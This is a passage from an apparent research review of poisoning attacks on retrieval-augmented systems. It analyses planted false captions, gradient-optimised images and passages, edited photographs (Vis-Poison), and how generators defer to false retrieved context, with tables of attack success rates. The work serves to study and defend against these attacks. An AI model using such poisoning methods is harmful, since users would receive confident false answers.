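| MultimodalQA, FLAVA | 69.1% | 38.3% | 48.0% |
| MultimodalQA, OpenCLIP | 97.8% | 43.5% | 53.0% |
| MultimodalQA, SigLIP | 15.2% | 86.5% | 91.6% |
| WebQA, CLIP | 66.1% | 89.1% | 64.5% |
| WebQA, FLAVA | 68.4% | 89.1% | 63.9% |
| WebQA, OpenCLIP | 78.5% | 94.1% | 66.7% |
| WebQA, SigLIP | 15.7% | 11.4% | 25.4% |

The headline success rate of 91.6% is for SigLIP on MultimodalQA. Before the attack, SigLIP found the genuine entry for only 15.2% of the questions, so the false captions faced little competition from genuine entries. With the other three retrievers, success on that dataset was about 50%, and with LLaVA as the generator it was between 37% and 40%.

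Some success rates are higher than the rate at which the search returned the false caption, partly because of how Edemacu and Shokri count successes. They count an answer as a success if it appears anywhere in the false caption, even if the generator never received that caption, and a caption may contain words that the model would have used anyway. The two rates probably also have different denominators, because every success rate for MultimodalQA matches a whole number of questions out of 202, while the retrieval rates match the full set of 230.

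On WebQA with SigLIP, the search returned the false caption for 11.4% of questions, but the success rate was 25.4%. Different denominators can't explain a gap that large, so at least about half of the successes must have occurred when the search did not return the caption. The other success rates presumably include some coincidental successes too.

The fall in correct answers is a safer measure of the harm because it doesn't depend on the wording of the false captions. With CLIP and BLIP-2, accuracy fell from 44.8% to 31.3% on MultimodalQA and from 36.0% to 5.8% on WebQA. On WebQA, the genuine entry was still in the context for 52.8% of the questions, so in many cases the generator must have answered wrongly even with the right evidence next to the false caption.

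That result is hard to reconcile with Ha and colleagues' control, in which false captions on genuine images had no measurable effect even when retrieved. The two studies use the same two datasets but differ in how the captions were written and how success was counted. Their generators may also have relied on text and images to different degrees. The kind of question could matter too, since a model can get the colour of a dress from the image but needs text for the year the photograph was taken. Neither study varies these factors one at a time, so the control doesn't establish that models generally rely on images over captions.

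Rewording the questions barely weakened the attack. With CLIP and BLIP-2, success fell from 50.0% to 48.5% on MultimodalQA and from 64.5% to 60.3% on WebQA. The candidate captions had been written for the original wording, but a reworded question means nearly the same thing, so it stays close to them.

### What each method alters and assumes

In all these targeted attacks, the attacker writes the text that goes with the image, and Liang and colleagues point out that the target answer comes mainly from that text. If a system captioned new images itself, as the one in *FAIRP* does, the attacker would have to mislead it through the image alone.

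| Method | What the attacker plants or alters | What it assumes | Question attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues, basic version | a generated picture with a matching false caption | the wording of the question | text, matched against images |
| Ha and colleagues, white-box version | the same, with small pixel changes | the wording, and the retriever's parameters | text, matched against images |
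| Liu and colleagues, dirty-label | a copy of the user's image with false text | the wording and the user's image | image and text together |
| Liu and colleagues, clean-label | a generated picture that fits its text, with small pixel changes | the wording, the user's image, and gradients from the retriever or a substitute | image and text together |
| Zhang and colleagues, single query | one image-text pair | the target query | image and text together |
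| Zhang and colleagues, class version | one pair, with its image moved toward the centre of a class | the class of queries, but no particular user's image | any image-and-text query in the class |
| Edemacu and Shokri | the caption or other metadata only | the wording, and a search that scores metadata | text, matched against images and metadata |

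## What does access to the retriever or the generator add?

Ha and colleagues ran their localized attack on the same questions with and without access to the retriever, so their results show how much that access adds. The two versions differ only in the pixel changes made possible by access to the retriever, and neither uses the parameters of the reranker or the generator.

The test covered 125 questions from MultimodalQA that two vision-language models had answered wrongly without retrieval. In the simplest system, CLIP searched the pictures and passed the top-ranked entry to LLaVA, an open vision-language model. The black-box entries reached LLaVA for 36.0% of the questions, and the attack succeeded on 22.4%. White-box access to CLIP raised these figures to 88.8% and 56.8%.

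### Retrieval accounts for most of the gain

The success rate could have risen because more entries reached LLaVA, because LLaVA followed them more often, or both. The identity that splits the attack success rate into its parts can separate these effects. It needs the rate at which the target answer appears when the search doesn't return the planted entry, and Ha and colleagues' control with blank images gives an estimate of 4.8%. With p for answer success given retrieval:

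black-box: 0.224 = 0.360 × p + 0.640 × 0.048, so p ≈ 0.54

white-box: 0.568 = 0.888 × p + 0.112 × 0.048, so p ≈ 0.63

If access had raised retrieval to 88.8% and left p at 0.54, the attack would have succeeded on about 48% of the questions. Better retrieval therefore accounts for about 26 of the 34 points gained.

This assumes that the target answer turns up by accident equally often on the questions where the search missed the entry and on all 125 questions in the control. The black-box estimate is sensitive to that assumption because the search missed the entry on 64% of the questions. If such accidents never happened, p would be nearly the same for both attacks, at 0.62 for the black-box attack and 0.64 for the white-box one. The search also returned the black-box entry for only 45 questions, so the gap between 54% and 63% amounts to about four questions.

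Ha and colleagues also tested systems with a reranker. In these systems, CLIP shortlisted five entries, and a vision-language model selected one to pass to the generator, based on either the picture alone or the picture and its caption. Each cell in the table gives the share of questions for which the planted entry reached the generator, followed by the attack success rate.

| Reranker and generator | Reranking | Black-box | White-box access to CLIP |
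|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | none | 36.0% / 22.4% | 88.8% / 56.8% |
| LLaVA | by picture | 43.2% / 36.8% | 60.8% / 47.2% |
| LLaVA | by picture and caption | 55.2% / 40.0% | 74.4% / 48.8% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | none | 36.0% / 26.4% | 88.8% / 55.2% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | by picture | 49.6% / 38.4% | 52.0% / 38.4% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | by picture and caption | 68.8% / 46.4% | 75.2% / 49.6% |

The best black-box result in any of these setups is 46.4%. Ha and colleagues report success of "up to 56%" under "restricted access" in their abstract, but that attacker had full access to the retriever, and only access to the reranker and the generator was restricted.

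The blank-image control rose to 8.8% when the reranker used pictures and 6.4% when it used pictures and captions. With these rates, the identity implies that LLaVA gave the target answer for 74% of the black-box entries and 72% of the white-box entries that remained after reranking by picture, and for 67% and 63% when the reranker also used captions. Access to the retriever therefore made no consistent difference to the answer once an entry had reached LLaVA.

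### Why reranking narrows the gap

Reranking helped the black-box attack and hurt the white-box one. With LLaVA, the white-box attack's lead shrank from 34 points to about 10. With Qwen-VL-Chat, its lead shrank from 29 points to 3 when the reranker used captions, and disappeared when the reranker used only pictures.

Ha and colleagues don't explain this, but a likely reason is that the reranker responds to what a picture visibly shows, which the pixel changes barely alter. A black-box picture that CLIP ranks third has no effect if the system passes on only CLIP's top entry. A reranker has a good chance of moving it to first place, because the attacker made the picture to fit the question. With Qwen-VL-Chat and captions, 68.8% of the black-box entries reached the generator, so CLIP must have put at least that many in its top five, although it ranked only 36.0% first.

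Reranking could do little to help white-box entries because CLIP already ranked 88.8% of them first. Reranking by picture alone, Qwen-VL-Chat kept only 52.0% of all white-box entries, so it must have rejected at least two in five of those on the shortlist. Some of these rejections were due to poor reranking. Before any attack, CLIP ranked the genuine entry first for 83.2% of the questions, but LLaVA, reranking by picture, chose it for only 66.4%. A reranker that makes this many mistakes will displace many top-ranked entries, genuine or planted.

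Gradients can also compensate for a poor picture, but less well for a poor caption. When Ha and colleagues used a different image generator at a lower quality setting, the black-box attack on the system without reranking succeeded on only 13.6% of the questions, while the white-box version succeeded on 55.2%. With captions from a small open language model, CLIP ranked every white-box entry first, but the attack succeeded on only 45.6% of the questions.

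### Entries built against another retriever

Ha and colleagues tested whether entries they had adjusted for CLIP would also work against similar models, by planting them in systems that used OpenCLIP or SigLIP. With OpenCLIP and no reranking, the search returned 52.8% of the adjusted entries, and the attack succeeded on 32.8% of the questions.

Much of that success did not depend on the pixel changes. The unadjusted black-box entries, planted in the same system, reached LLaVA 44.8% of the time and succeeded on 27.2% of the questions. The changes therefore added 34 points on CLIP, the model they were made for, and about 6 points on OpenCLIP. With reranking by picture and caption, they raised success by 8 points, from 38.4% to 46.4%.

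The entries with captions from the small language model transferred much better. On OpenCLIP without reranking, pixel changes raised their success rate from 8.8% to 32.0%. These entries had also done better on CLIP, where all of them ranked first, so their pixels may have been more thoroughly optimised. With reranking by picture, the gain disappeared (21.6% without the pixel changes and 20.8% with them).

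Ha and colleagues report that the transferred entries roughly halved the rate at which SigLIP retrieved genuine entries. This is weak evidence that the pixel changes transferred, because unadjusted entries can reduce retrieval nearly as much. On OpenCLIP, unadjusted entries cut the retrieval of genuine entries from 85% to 48%, and adjusted entries cut it to 42%.

### Access to one model at a time

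A more direct way to compare the two kinds of access is to give the attacker one without the other. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, did this for systems that search screenshots of document pages. The corpus held 1,000 pages without captions, and the attacker added one more. The attacker starts from an unrelated page and makes small pixel changes that reduce a combined loss:

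L = λ_R · L_R + λ_G · L_G

L_R falls as the page moves closer to the target question in the retriever's embedding space, and L_G falls as the generator becomes more likely to produce the target answer when the page is in its context. The weights λ_R and λ_G set how much each loss counts.

Shereen and colleagues attacked one question at a time, using five different starting pages, three retrievers (CLIP, ColPali and GME) and three small open generators. To measure the effect on the answer separately from retrieval, they gave the generator the planted page as its only context. They used a text encoder to score how similar the response was to the target answer. A score of 1 means the two match word for word, but failed attacks still score above 0 because right and wrong answers to the same question resemble each other. Pages that failed to transfer scored 0.46.

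The table gives averages over the retrievers and generators.

| What the attacker can access | Page ranked first | Page in the top five | Similarity to the target answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever and generator | 76% | 98% | 0.87 |
| Retriever only | 76% | 98% | 0.45 |
| Generator only | 0% | 0% | 0.85 |
| Neither; page optimised against other models | 0% | 0% | 0.46 |
| Neither; page drawn by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 100% | 0.47 |
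| Neither; page drawn by GPT-5 | 33% | 40% | about 0.7 |

Access to the retriever helped a page rank, and access to the generator helped it change the answer, but each had almost no effect on the other stage. A page optimised for the right retriever and the wrong generator ranked as high as one optimised for both, but it changed the answer no more than an attack that failed to transfer. A page optimised for the right generator and the wrong retriever would have been effective if the search had returned it, but the search never did.

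An attacker who doesn't know which models a system uses might optimise a page against several candidates at once. Even when the real models were among the candidates, this worked reliably only for CLIP. The page ranked first in every trial with CLIP, in 40% with ColPali and in none with GME. When the real models were not among the candidates, the page never reached the top five.

The drawn pages did better than any transferred page, although the attacker needed no gradients to make them. Shereen and colleagues attribute this to the readable text on the pages, which both the retriever and the generator can process. But the pages drawn by Gemini ranked high and barely changed the answers, while those drawn by GPT-5 changed the answers more but often failed to rank. Each combination of models had only five trials, so small differences between these averages mean little.

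### What generator access adds to a text attack

Access to the generator makes a much larger difference in text attacks. *Joint-GCG* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave the attacker the parameters of both the retriever and the generator. The attack planted one passage per question, using passages released by Zou and colleagues with a string of characters added to each. It changes this string step by step to make the passage rank higher and the generator more likely to give the target answer.

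The two models split text into different tokens, so their gradients do not refer to the same units. Wang and colleagues first translate the retriever's gradient into the generator's vocabulary and then combine the two:

G = (1 − α) · G_gen + α · G_ret

Here α is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how the planted passage scores against the genuine search results. The attacker therefore needs to see those results as well as the models' parameters.

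The next table compares the success rate of the original passages, which need no access, with that of the optimised ones. The system passed five texts to the generator, and an attack counted as successful if the target answer appeared anywhere in the response.

| Dataset and retriever | Llama 3 8B, no access | Llama 3 8B, access to both models | Qwen2 7B, no access | Qwen2 7B, access to both models |
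|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-MARCO, Contriever | 51% | 94% | 49% | 96% |
| Natural Questions, Contriever | 50% | 92% | 34% | 95% |
| HotpotQA, Contriever | 59% | 97% | 60% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO, BGE | 31% | 87% | 27% | 92% |
| Natural Questions, BGE | 39% | 93% | 31% | 98% |
| HotpotQA, BGE | 46% | 99% | 46% | 99% |

Access to both the retriever and the generator raised success rates by 38 to 67 points. Zou and colleagues had needed five false texts per question to reach rates like those in the white-box columns, so access to the generator can replace extra entries.

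On MS-MARCO with Contriever, the search already returned 98% of the unoptimised passages, so nearly all of the rise from 51% to 94% must come from access to the generator. With BGE, the search returned only 70% of the unoptimised passages but 99% of the optimised ones, so better retrieval and access to the generator both contributed.

Wang and colleagues also tested a version of the attack that used gradients from the generator alone. On Natural Questions with Contriever and Llama 3, 72% of the planted passages reached the generator and the attack succeeded on 72% of the questions, so a passage that was retrieved almost always worked. With gradients from both the retriever and the generator, 99% of the passages reached the generator and the attack succeeded on 92% of the questions.

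These results depend heavily on the attacker seeing what else the search returns. In another test, Wang and colleagues still gave the attacker all the parameters of both models, but the attacker optimised the passage against texts that a language model had written about each question instead of the real search results. On MS-MARCO, the attack on Llama 3 then succeeded 62% of the time with Contriever and 41% with BGE, only 10 or 11 points above the unoptimised passages. The results with Qwen2 were similar. Optimisation added about a fifth as much as it did when the attacker knew the competing texts. The string is probably fitted to a particular context, including the genuine texts next to it, and loses much of its effect when they change.

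Transfer between generators was also weak. With the BGE retriever on MS-MARCO, passages optimised for Llama 3 succeeded on 41% of questions when Qwen2 wrote the answer, compared with 27% for unoptimised passages. In the other direction, the rates were 41% and 31%. On GPT-4o, a commercial model whose parameters are hidden, optimisation added 2 percentage points.

The evidence that optimised passages transfer between retrievers is clearer from Contriever to BGE than in the opposite direction. BGE returned 80% to 87% of the passages optimised for Contriever, compared with 70% of the unoptimised ones. Passages optimised for BGE with Llama 3 as the generator reached Contriever's top five 96% of the time, slightly less often than the unoptimised ones. Wang and colleagues describe the transfer as strong because the search still returned 80% to 100% of the passages, but these passages also contain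 the question, which could itself help them get retrieved.

### One entry against every question

Ha and colleagues gave the attacker access to the reranker and generator only in their untargeted attack, which tries to spoil the answers to all questions. One version needs access only to the retriever. It plants five entries, moves their pictures toward the embeddings of all the questions and adds captions that assert their relevance. The other version uses the parameters of the retriever, reranker and generator and plants a single entry. Its picture has to rank high, get the reranker to rate it as relevant and make the generator reply "sorry".

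The table gives the share of MultimodalQA questions that the system answered correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Reranker, generator | Reranking | Before the attack | Retriever access, five entries | Full access, one entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none, LLaVA | none | 59.2% | 8.8% | 9.6% |
| LLaVA, LLaVA | by picture | 51.2% | 8.8% | 23.2% |
| LLaVA, LLaVA | by picture and caption | 56.8% | 8.8% | 18.4% |
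| none, Qwen-VL-Chat | none | 56.0% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, Qwen-VL-Chat | by picture | 46.4% | 8.8% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, Qwen-VL-Chat | by picture and caption | 55.2% | 8.8% | 12.8% |
| LLaVA, Qwen-VL-Chat | by picture | 49.6% | 8.8% | 47.2% |
| LLaVA, Qwen-VL-Chat | by picture and caption | 51.2% | 8.8% | 46.4% |

The comparison does not isolate the effect of access, because the number of planted entries also changes. Five planted entries can fill the whole shortlist and leave the reranker no genuine entries to choose, which would explain why accuracy is the same 8.8% in every setup. The models presumably get that share right without useful evidence. A single planted entry leaves four places for genuine ones.

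The rows without reranking give a fairer comparison because only one entry reaches the generator. Full access made no real difference with LLaVA and lowered accuracy by a further 7 points with Qwen-VL-Chat. It could add little because losing the genuine evidence had already caused most of the drop in accuracy. Full access mattered more on WebQA, where the generator receives two entries. Accuracy there fell to 0.6% or less, compared with at least 12.7% under retriever-only access.

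Full access lowered accuracy by only 2.4 and 4.8 points when the reranker and generator were different models. Ha and colleagues had optimised the picture for that exact pair of models, so poor transfer does not explain the small effect. They suggest that the models' different embedding spaces make the optimisation harder. Even when one model does both jobs, the attack is sensitive to how the attacker weights its three aims. With Qwen-VL-Chat and reranking by picture, accuracy after the attack ranged from 0.8% to 31.2%, depending on the weighting.

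Newer retrievers may resist this kind of attack even when the attacker has full access. Shereen and colleagues also built pages meant to rank first for every question. With CLIP, these pages ranked first for 90% to 98% of questions not used to build them. With ColPali and GME, they never ranked first, and on a second set of documents they ranked first for at most 5% of questions. CLIP places questions in one region of its embedding space and images in another, so an image moved among the questions can outrank every genuine image. ColPali and GME mix the two, so no single region is close to all the questions. Ha and colleagues built their untargeted attacks for CLIP, so their results probably overstate what the same access would achieve against newer retrievers.

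### When a copy of the query replaces access

Access to the retriever adds little when the attacker can copy the query the user will submit. With access, the attacker can use gradients to make an entry more similar to the query, but an exact copy already has the highest possible similarity, whatever the model's parameters are.

In Zou and colleagues' text attack, only part of the planted passage copies the question, but the black-box passages already filled nearly all the places in the context. White-box access could therefore improve little, and the two versions had similar success rates. Copying the question does not always work as well. In Wang and colleagues' test, BGE returned only 70% of such passages.

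In Ha and colleagues' localized attack, the search ignores captions, so the attacker can't use them as a shortcut. This probably explains why access to the retriever helped so much there.

Liu and colleagues attacked systems whose users submit a photograph, which an attacker can copy. The dirty-label attack plants such a copy and needs no access to the retriever or the generator. Across eight generators, it succeeded on an average of 98% of InfoSeek questions and 94% of OVEN questions. The clean-label attack, which uses the retriever's gradients, averaged 90% and 86%.

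Gradients can still be useful to the clean-label attacker, because that attacker also has to keep the picture and text consistent with each other. Liu and colleagues removed parts of each attack in turn, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the generator. Each cell in the next table gives the share of the three retrieved entries that were planted, followed by the attack success rate.

| Planted entry | Needs gradients | InfoSeek | OVEN |
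|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the user's photograph, text repeats the question | no | 100% / 98% | 100% / 96% |
| Copy of the user's photograph, question left out | no | 75% / 76% | 92% / 76% |
| Generated picture with adjusted pixels, text repeats the question | yes | 97% / 94% | 95% / 88% |
| Generated picture with adjusted pixels, question left out | yes | 42% / 32% | 71% / 36% |
| Generated picture without pixel changes, text repeats the question | no | 31% / 28% | 31% / 22% |

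For an attacker who must use a picture that fits the false text, gradients raised the success rate from 28% to 94% on InfoSeek and from 22% to 88% on OVEN. Copying the user's photograph worked slightly better and did not require gradients. Repeating the exact wording of the question in the planted text also helped, particularly for the attacker with gradients, whose success rate on InfoSeek fell to 32% without it. An attacker who knew the photograph but had no access to any model exceeded 32% even without repeating the question.

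A copied photograph also depends less on the particular retriever. When Liu and colleagues replaced the default retriever with two other CLIP-type models, the dirty-label attack, which uses a copied photograph, still succeeded on 98% and 96% of the InfoSeek questions. The success rate of the clean-label attack, which optimises its pictures using gradients, fell from 94% to 86% and 76%. They suggest that the best settings for the clean-label attack differ between retrievers, which implies they optimised the pictures again for each one. If so, that attack lost up to 18 points even with access to the new retriever, and pictures optimised for a different retriever would probably do worse.

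## Can an image mislead when no false text comes with it?

Most of the image attacks described so far depend on false text. Ju and colleagues adapted several earlier methods, including those of Ha and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, to a system that accepts only images and writes the captions itself, so the attacker can't supply false text. The attacks succeeded on an average of 2.3% of questions. A copy of the user's photograph could still reach the generator, but its caption was accurate and did no harm. Pictures whose pixels the attacker had adjusted to work with false text dropped out of the top three results without that text.

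An image can still mislead such a system if the picture itself shows something false. Liang and colleagues used this idea in Vis-Poison, an attack they published in August 2026. The attacker plants one image per question, with no accompanying text, and has no access to any part of the system. Shereen and colleagues had also planted images without captions, but their attack needed gradients or relied on readable text within the page.

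### Changing one detail

The attacker starts from a genuine picture that answers the question correctly and changes the detail on which the answer depends:

I_p = T(q, a, I_c)

The attacker edits a genuine picture so that it supports a chosen wrong answer to a question. One question asks for the colour of the downspouts on the Bull & Stirrup, a pub in Chester. They are red, but the edited photograph shows them as black. Another asks what Rembrandt holds in his self-portrait as Saint Paul, and the edit replaces his book with a sword.

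A picture made from scratch might not match the question as well as an edited photograph, which keeps the features of the real species. An image generator asked for a blue-chinned sapphire, a species of hummingbird, may draw a generic blue bird.

Liang and colleagues automated the work with two models. A vision-language model describes the smallest change that would make the target answer true, and an image editor makes the change. The vision-language model then checks whether the result clearly supports the target answer. With one attempt allowed per question, 73% of the pictures passed this check. The success rates below cover only the questions whose pictures passed.

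### What the caption leaves out

In a system that searches by caption, a model describes each picture before anyone has asked about it, so it tends to describe the main subject. A caption for the pub photograph would probably mention the building and the street but not the downspouts, so it would be equally true of the edited version. It would still match a question about the pub, and a fact-checker would find nothing false in it, although the text checks that Liang and colleagues tried did block 23% of such captions. The generator, however, receives the picture together with the question, which directs it to the downspouts.

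Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a small Qwen model and a photograph of a rooster. The model's attention covered the whole bird when it wrote a caption, but moved to the foot when it answered a question about the number of toes.

Ju and colleagues provide broader but less direct evidence from 1,000 images. They blurred one small window of each image at a time and recorded which positions most affected the caption and which most affected the search for a given question. The fifth of positions that most affected the caption overlapped by 30.9% with the fifth that most affected the search, compared with 20.1% expected by chance. Captioning and searching therefore depended mostly on different parts of the image. Ju and colleagues did not test which parts matter for answering.

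When a system searches pictures and text in a shared embedding space, it doesn't use captions, so an edited picture's own embedding must stay close to the question's. Liang and colleagues compared the embeddings of 180 edited pictures and their captions with those of the originals. The cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) was below 0.2 for 98.9% of the pictures and 88.3% of the captions. That threshold is loose because the scores of competing pictures can differ by far less than 0.2, so how often the search returned the edited pictures is better evidence.

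### Retrieval and end-to-end success

The questions came from the dataset introduced in *WebQA* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2021). Its image questions concern photographs from Wikimedia Commons, mainly of animals, plants, landmarks and buildings. Liang and colleagues selected 1,260 questions and planted the edited pictures in corpora of 1,000, 10,000 and 30,000 photographs from either COCO or Flickr30k, two public collections. They tested the caption search with captions written by nine models, and the shared embedding space with three retrievers. Only the top-ranked picture went to the generator.

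The table gives the share of questions for which the edited picture ranked first.

| Search method | COCO, 1,000 | COCO, 10,000 | COCO, 30,000 | Flickr30k, 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (highest of nine) | 93% | 85% | 80% | 88% |
| Captions by Llama 4 Scout (lowest of nine) | 81% | 65% | 57% | 67% |
| Shared space, Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 95% | 89% | 84% | 88% |
| Shared space, SigLIP | 93% | 82% | 77% | 75% |
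| Shared space, CLIP | 89% | 75% | 67% | 71% |

On COCO, the share of edited pictures that the search missed roughly doubled when the collection grew from 1,000 to 10,000 photographs, and rose by about another third at 30,000, the largest size tested. WebQA's collection is much larger, with about 390,000 images.

Claude's captions made the edited pictures easiest to find, perhaps because they identify the subject more precisely. Such captions would also help users find genuine pictures. Liang and colleagues don't report how often the search would have found the unedited originals, so it is unclear how many misses the edits caused and how many were ordinary search errors.

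With 30,000 photographs, the end-to-end attack success rate was 40% to 65% across all combinations of search method, photograph collection and generator. The search method and the collection affected success more than the generator did. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing the answers, success ranged from 41% to 62%, depending on the rest of the system. The other five generators, including GPT-5.4, had similar ranges, with lower and upper ends that differed by less than 5 points in any given type of system.

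### When the model already has the right answer

A generator that can answer correctly without any picture has a basis for rejecting a false one. To measure how much this helps, Liang and colleagues first asked each generator every question with no picture, and then gave it the edited picture directly, without a search. They defined two rates for the edited picture:

override rate = P(target answer with edited picture | correct answer without a picture)

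induction rate = P(target answer with edited picture | no correct answer without a picture)

They also sorted the questions by difficulty, using two open models. A question was easy if both models answered it correctly without a picture and hard if both failed. They discarded questions that only one model answered correctly. The next table gives averages over the six generators.

| | Easy | Hard | All |
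|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without a picture | 78.1% | 20.6% | 49.3% |
| Correct with the genuine picture | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.6% |
| Target answer with the edited picture | 63.3% | 76.4% | 69.8% |
| Override rate | 60.6% | 69.1% | 62.4% |

The induction rate follows from the other figures:

0.698 = 0.493 × 0.624 + 0.507 × induction rate, so induction rate ≈ 0.77

The edited picture produced the target answer about 77% of the time when the generator had lacked the right answer before seeing it, and 62% of the time when the generator had answered correctly. Prior knowledge made the attack somewhat less likely to succeed but usually did not prevent it.

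On hard questions, the edited picture led to the target answer slightly more often than the genuine picture led to the right one, so the generators seem to have used false details as readily as true ones. On easy questions, the edited picture's success rate was 30 points lower than the genuine picture's.

The override rate probably overstates how often a picture overrides what a model has learned, because the model can guess some answers correctly. WebQA includes yes-or-no questions, choices between named options, and questions about colours and numbers. If a fifth of the correct answers given without a picture were lucky guesses, and the edited picture changed those 77% of the time, the override rate for the rest would be about 59%, only slightly lower than the overall rate.

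The generators had instructions to answer from the retrieved picture, so one that answered "black" may just have been describing the photograph. The user still reads a false answer, but the result doesn't show how the generators would answer if instructed to compare the picture with their own knowledge.

Other experiments suggest that models often answer from the picture even when the question asks for general knowledge. *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) gave three open models pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour most objects of that kind are. Accuracy was 38% to 47%, compared with 84% to 87% when the picture showed the usual colour. In a similar test of five open models, *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy fell from at least 92% to between 18% and 56%.

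Lietzow and colleagues also identified a group of attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the input, that affected whether the models answered from the picture or from memory. These made up 2.5% to 4.8% of all heads. Switching them off changed 68% to 96% of the memory-based answers to the colour in the picture, but changed at most 7.5% of the answers that already described the picture. These models appear to follow the picture by default and to need extra processing to recall the usual fact.

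The pattern extends beyond colour. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, had two open models complete sentences such as "The wolf is howling at the". Without a picture, the models favoured common-sense endings such as "moon". When each sentence came with a picture that contradicted common sense, such as a wolf howling at the sun, one model favoured the common-sense ending only 27% of the time and the other only 24%. These three studies help explain the tendency, but their models have at most 12 billion parameters, so the results don't predict how strong it is in a large commercial model.

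### Some details are easier to falsify

The success of the edited picture, once the generator had received it, varied widely with the type of edit.

| What the edit changes | Target answer given |
|---|---|
| Colour | 86.9% |
| An object or part, replaced by another | 83.0% |
| A sign, label or number in the scene | 78.6% |
| Texture, material or pattern | 76.3% |
| A person's pose, action or appearance | 74.0% |
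| Shape or size | 59.2% |
| Background or setting | 58.7% |
| Number of objects or details | 58.0% |
| Position or arrangement | 53.9% |

Liang and colleagues suggest that the less successful edits require more precise spatial or numerical reasoning. A generator can readily identify a pipe as black, but it has to count the stars on a coin to detect that one is missing.

A model's prior knowledge may also make image edits that change a count less effective. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested five commercial models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on altered pictures of familiar things, such as birds with three legs and an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. The models answered correctly only 17% of the time, and about 76% of their answers matched the familiar version. They made no mistakes on unaltered pictures of the same kinds of subject.

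Differences between the tasks may explain why this seems to contradict the finding that pictures override memory. Vo and colleagues mostly changed small details of famous subjects, where the model has a strong expectation and must count carefully to notice the change. Many WebQA subjects are obscure. Few models are likely to firmly remember how many stars appear on an 1849 Liberty head coin, which may be why changes of number still worked 58% of the time in Vis-Poison. The generators were also newer.

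Liang and colleagues tested equal numbers of each type of edit, although colour edits made up 23.5% of the pictures they had built and layout edits 4.0%. Weighting each type by its share of those pictures would raise the average success rate from about 70% to 73%.

The attack works only on questions that a picture can answer. Ju and colleagues classed 801 of their 1,000 test questions as non-visual, such as when a building was constructed or who created an artwork. Editing a photograph of the building can't easily supply a false date. Their own attack aims for any wrong answer, and it can affect such questions because it alters the pixels of unrelated pictures so that they displace the useful ones. But the attacker needs the parameters of the retriever's image encoder and of the captioning model.

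### Competition from the original picture

The end-to-end results have a more serious limitation. Liang and colleagues describe adding the edited pictures to corpora of COCO or Flickr30k photographs, but they don't mention adding the originals. The edited photograph of the pub in Chester was therefore apparently never ranked against the real one.

The edited picture also had few other relevant images to compete with. *Microsoft COCO* (2014) collects images of 91 common types of object in ordinary indoor and outdoor scenes, and Flickr30k also consists of everyday photographs. Most of these images are unrelated to a particular pub, bird species or painting. Even so, CLIP ranked the edited picture first for only 67% of questions in the larger COCO corpus.

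In a real collection, the original would often be present, because the attacker needs a genuine picture to edit and may well take it from the same public source. The edited version would then have to outscore a nearly identical picture. If the edit were as likely to raise the score as to lower it, the edited picture would rank higher about half the time. That would halve both retrieval success and end-to-end success, leaving the latter between about 20% and 33%. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody has measured how the edits affect ranking against the original. In Ha and colleagues' black-box test, which kept the genuine entries in the corpus, the forged pictures ranked first for 36% of questions.

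The WebQA dataset could provide a harder test. Chang and colleagues collected about 16 distractor images for each image question by searching for pictures with similar descriptions or content. Adding these and the original images to the corpus would show how well the attack works when planted images compete with relevant ones.

Giving the generator more pictures reduced the attack's success only a little. Liang and colleagues took 180 questions for which the edited picture had ranked first in the larger COCO corpus and gave the generator the top three pictures instead of one. Average attack success fell from 70.6% to 63.1%, with the smallest drop for Qwen3.5 (3.3 points) and the largest for Llama 4 Maverick (11.1 points). But if the original pictures were absent, the two extra pictures were everyday photographs that could hardly contradict the edited one. In that case, the test measures the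 effect of distraction and provides little information about the effect of conflicting evidence.

*KOALA* (Carragher, Rao and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing a conflict. It took WebQA questions that require two pictures and altered one so that the two supported different answers. The correct response was to say that the question couldn't be answered from them. Without special training, the models did so less than 1% of the time and otherwise chose between the two answers roughly at random. Most of these models were small, and all are now old. If newer generators behave similarly, showing them both the original and the edited picture would also cut the attack's success by about half.

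The number of planted pictures also matters. In one of Ju and colleagues' tests, the search returned at least one planted picture among the top three for every question. The attack succeeded 22.8% of the time with one planted picture and 95.2% with three, which could fill the entire context. A single edited picture that directly shows a false answer would probably do better than one of their unrelated pictures, but it can't crowd out the original as three can.

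## How much depends on the model that writes the answer?

A generator that receives a false passage may still answer correctly, because it learned the right answer in training or because a genuine passage retrieved with the false one contains it. Researchers call these contradictions between sources knowledge conflicts. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes a context-memory conflict, where the context contradicts the model's own knowledge, from an inter-context conflict, where retrieved passages contradict each other. A single planted passage usually causes both kinds of conflict.

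Developers want the model to follow retrieved text even when it contradicts what the model learned in training, because the text may be newer or more specialised. If a shop shortened its return period last week, a model that relied on its training would give customers the old one. The same deference helps false passages mislead the model, because the text alone rarely shows whether a surprising statement is a correction or a fabrication.

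### How far models defer to a document

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) measured how often five models defer to false context, using 450 factual questions such as who directed a particular film. When one false sentence preceded the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of these questions correctly without the false sentence, so the rest involved no conflict with a correct answer. But even if every question on which it resisted the false sentence was among that 62%, it still abandoned a correct answer about 97% of the time.

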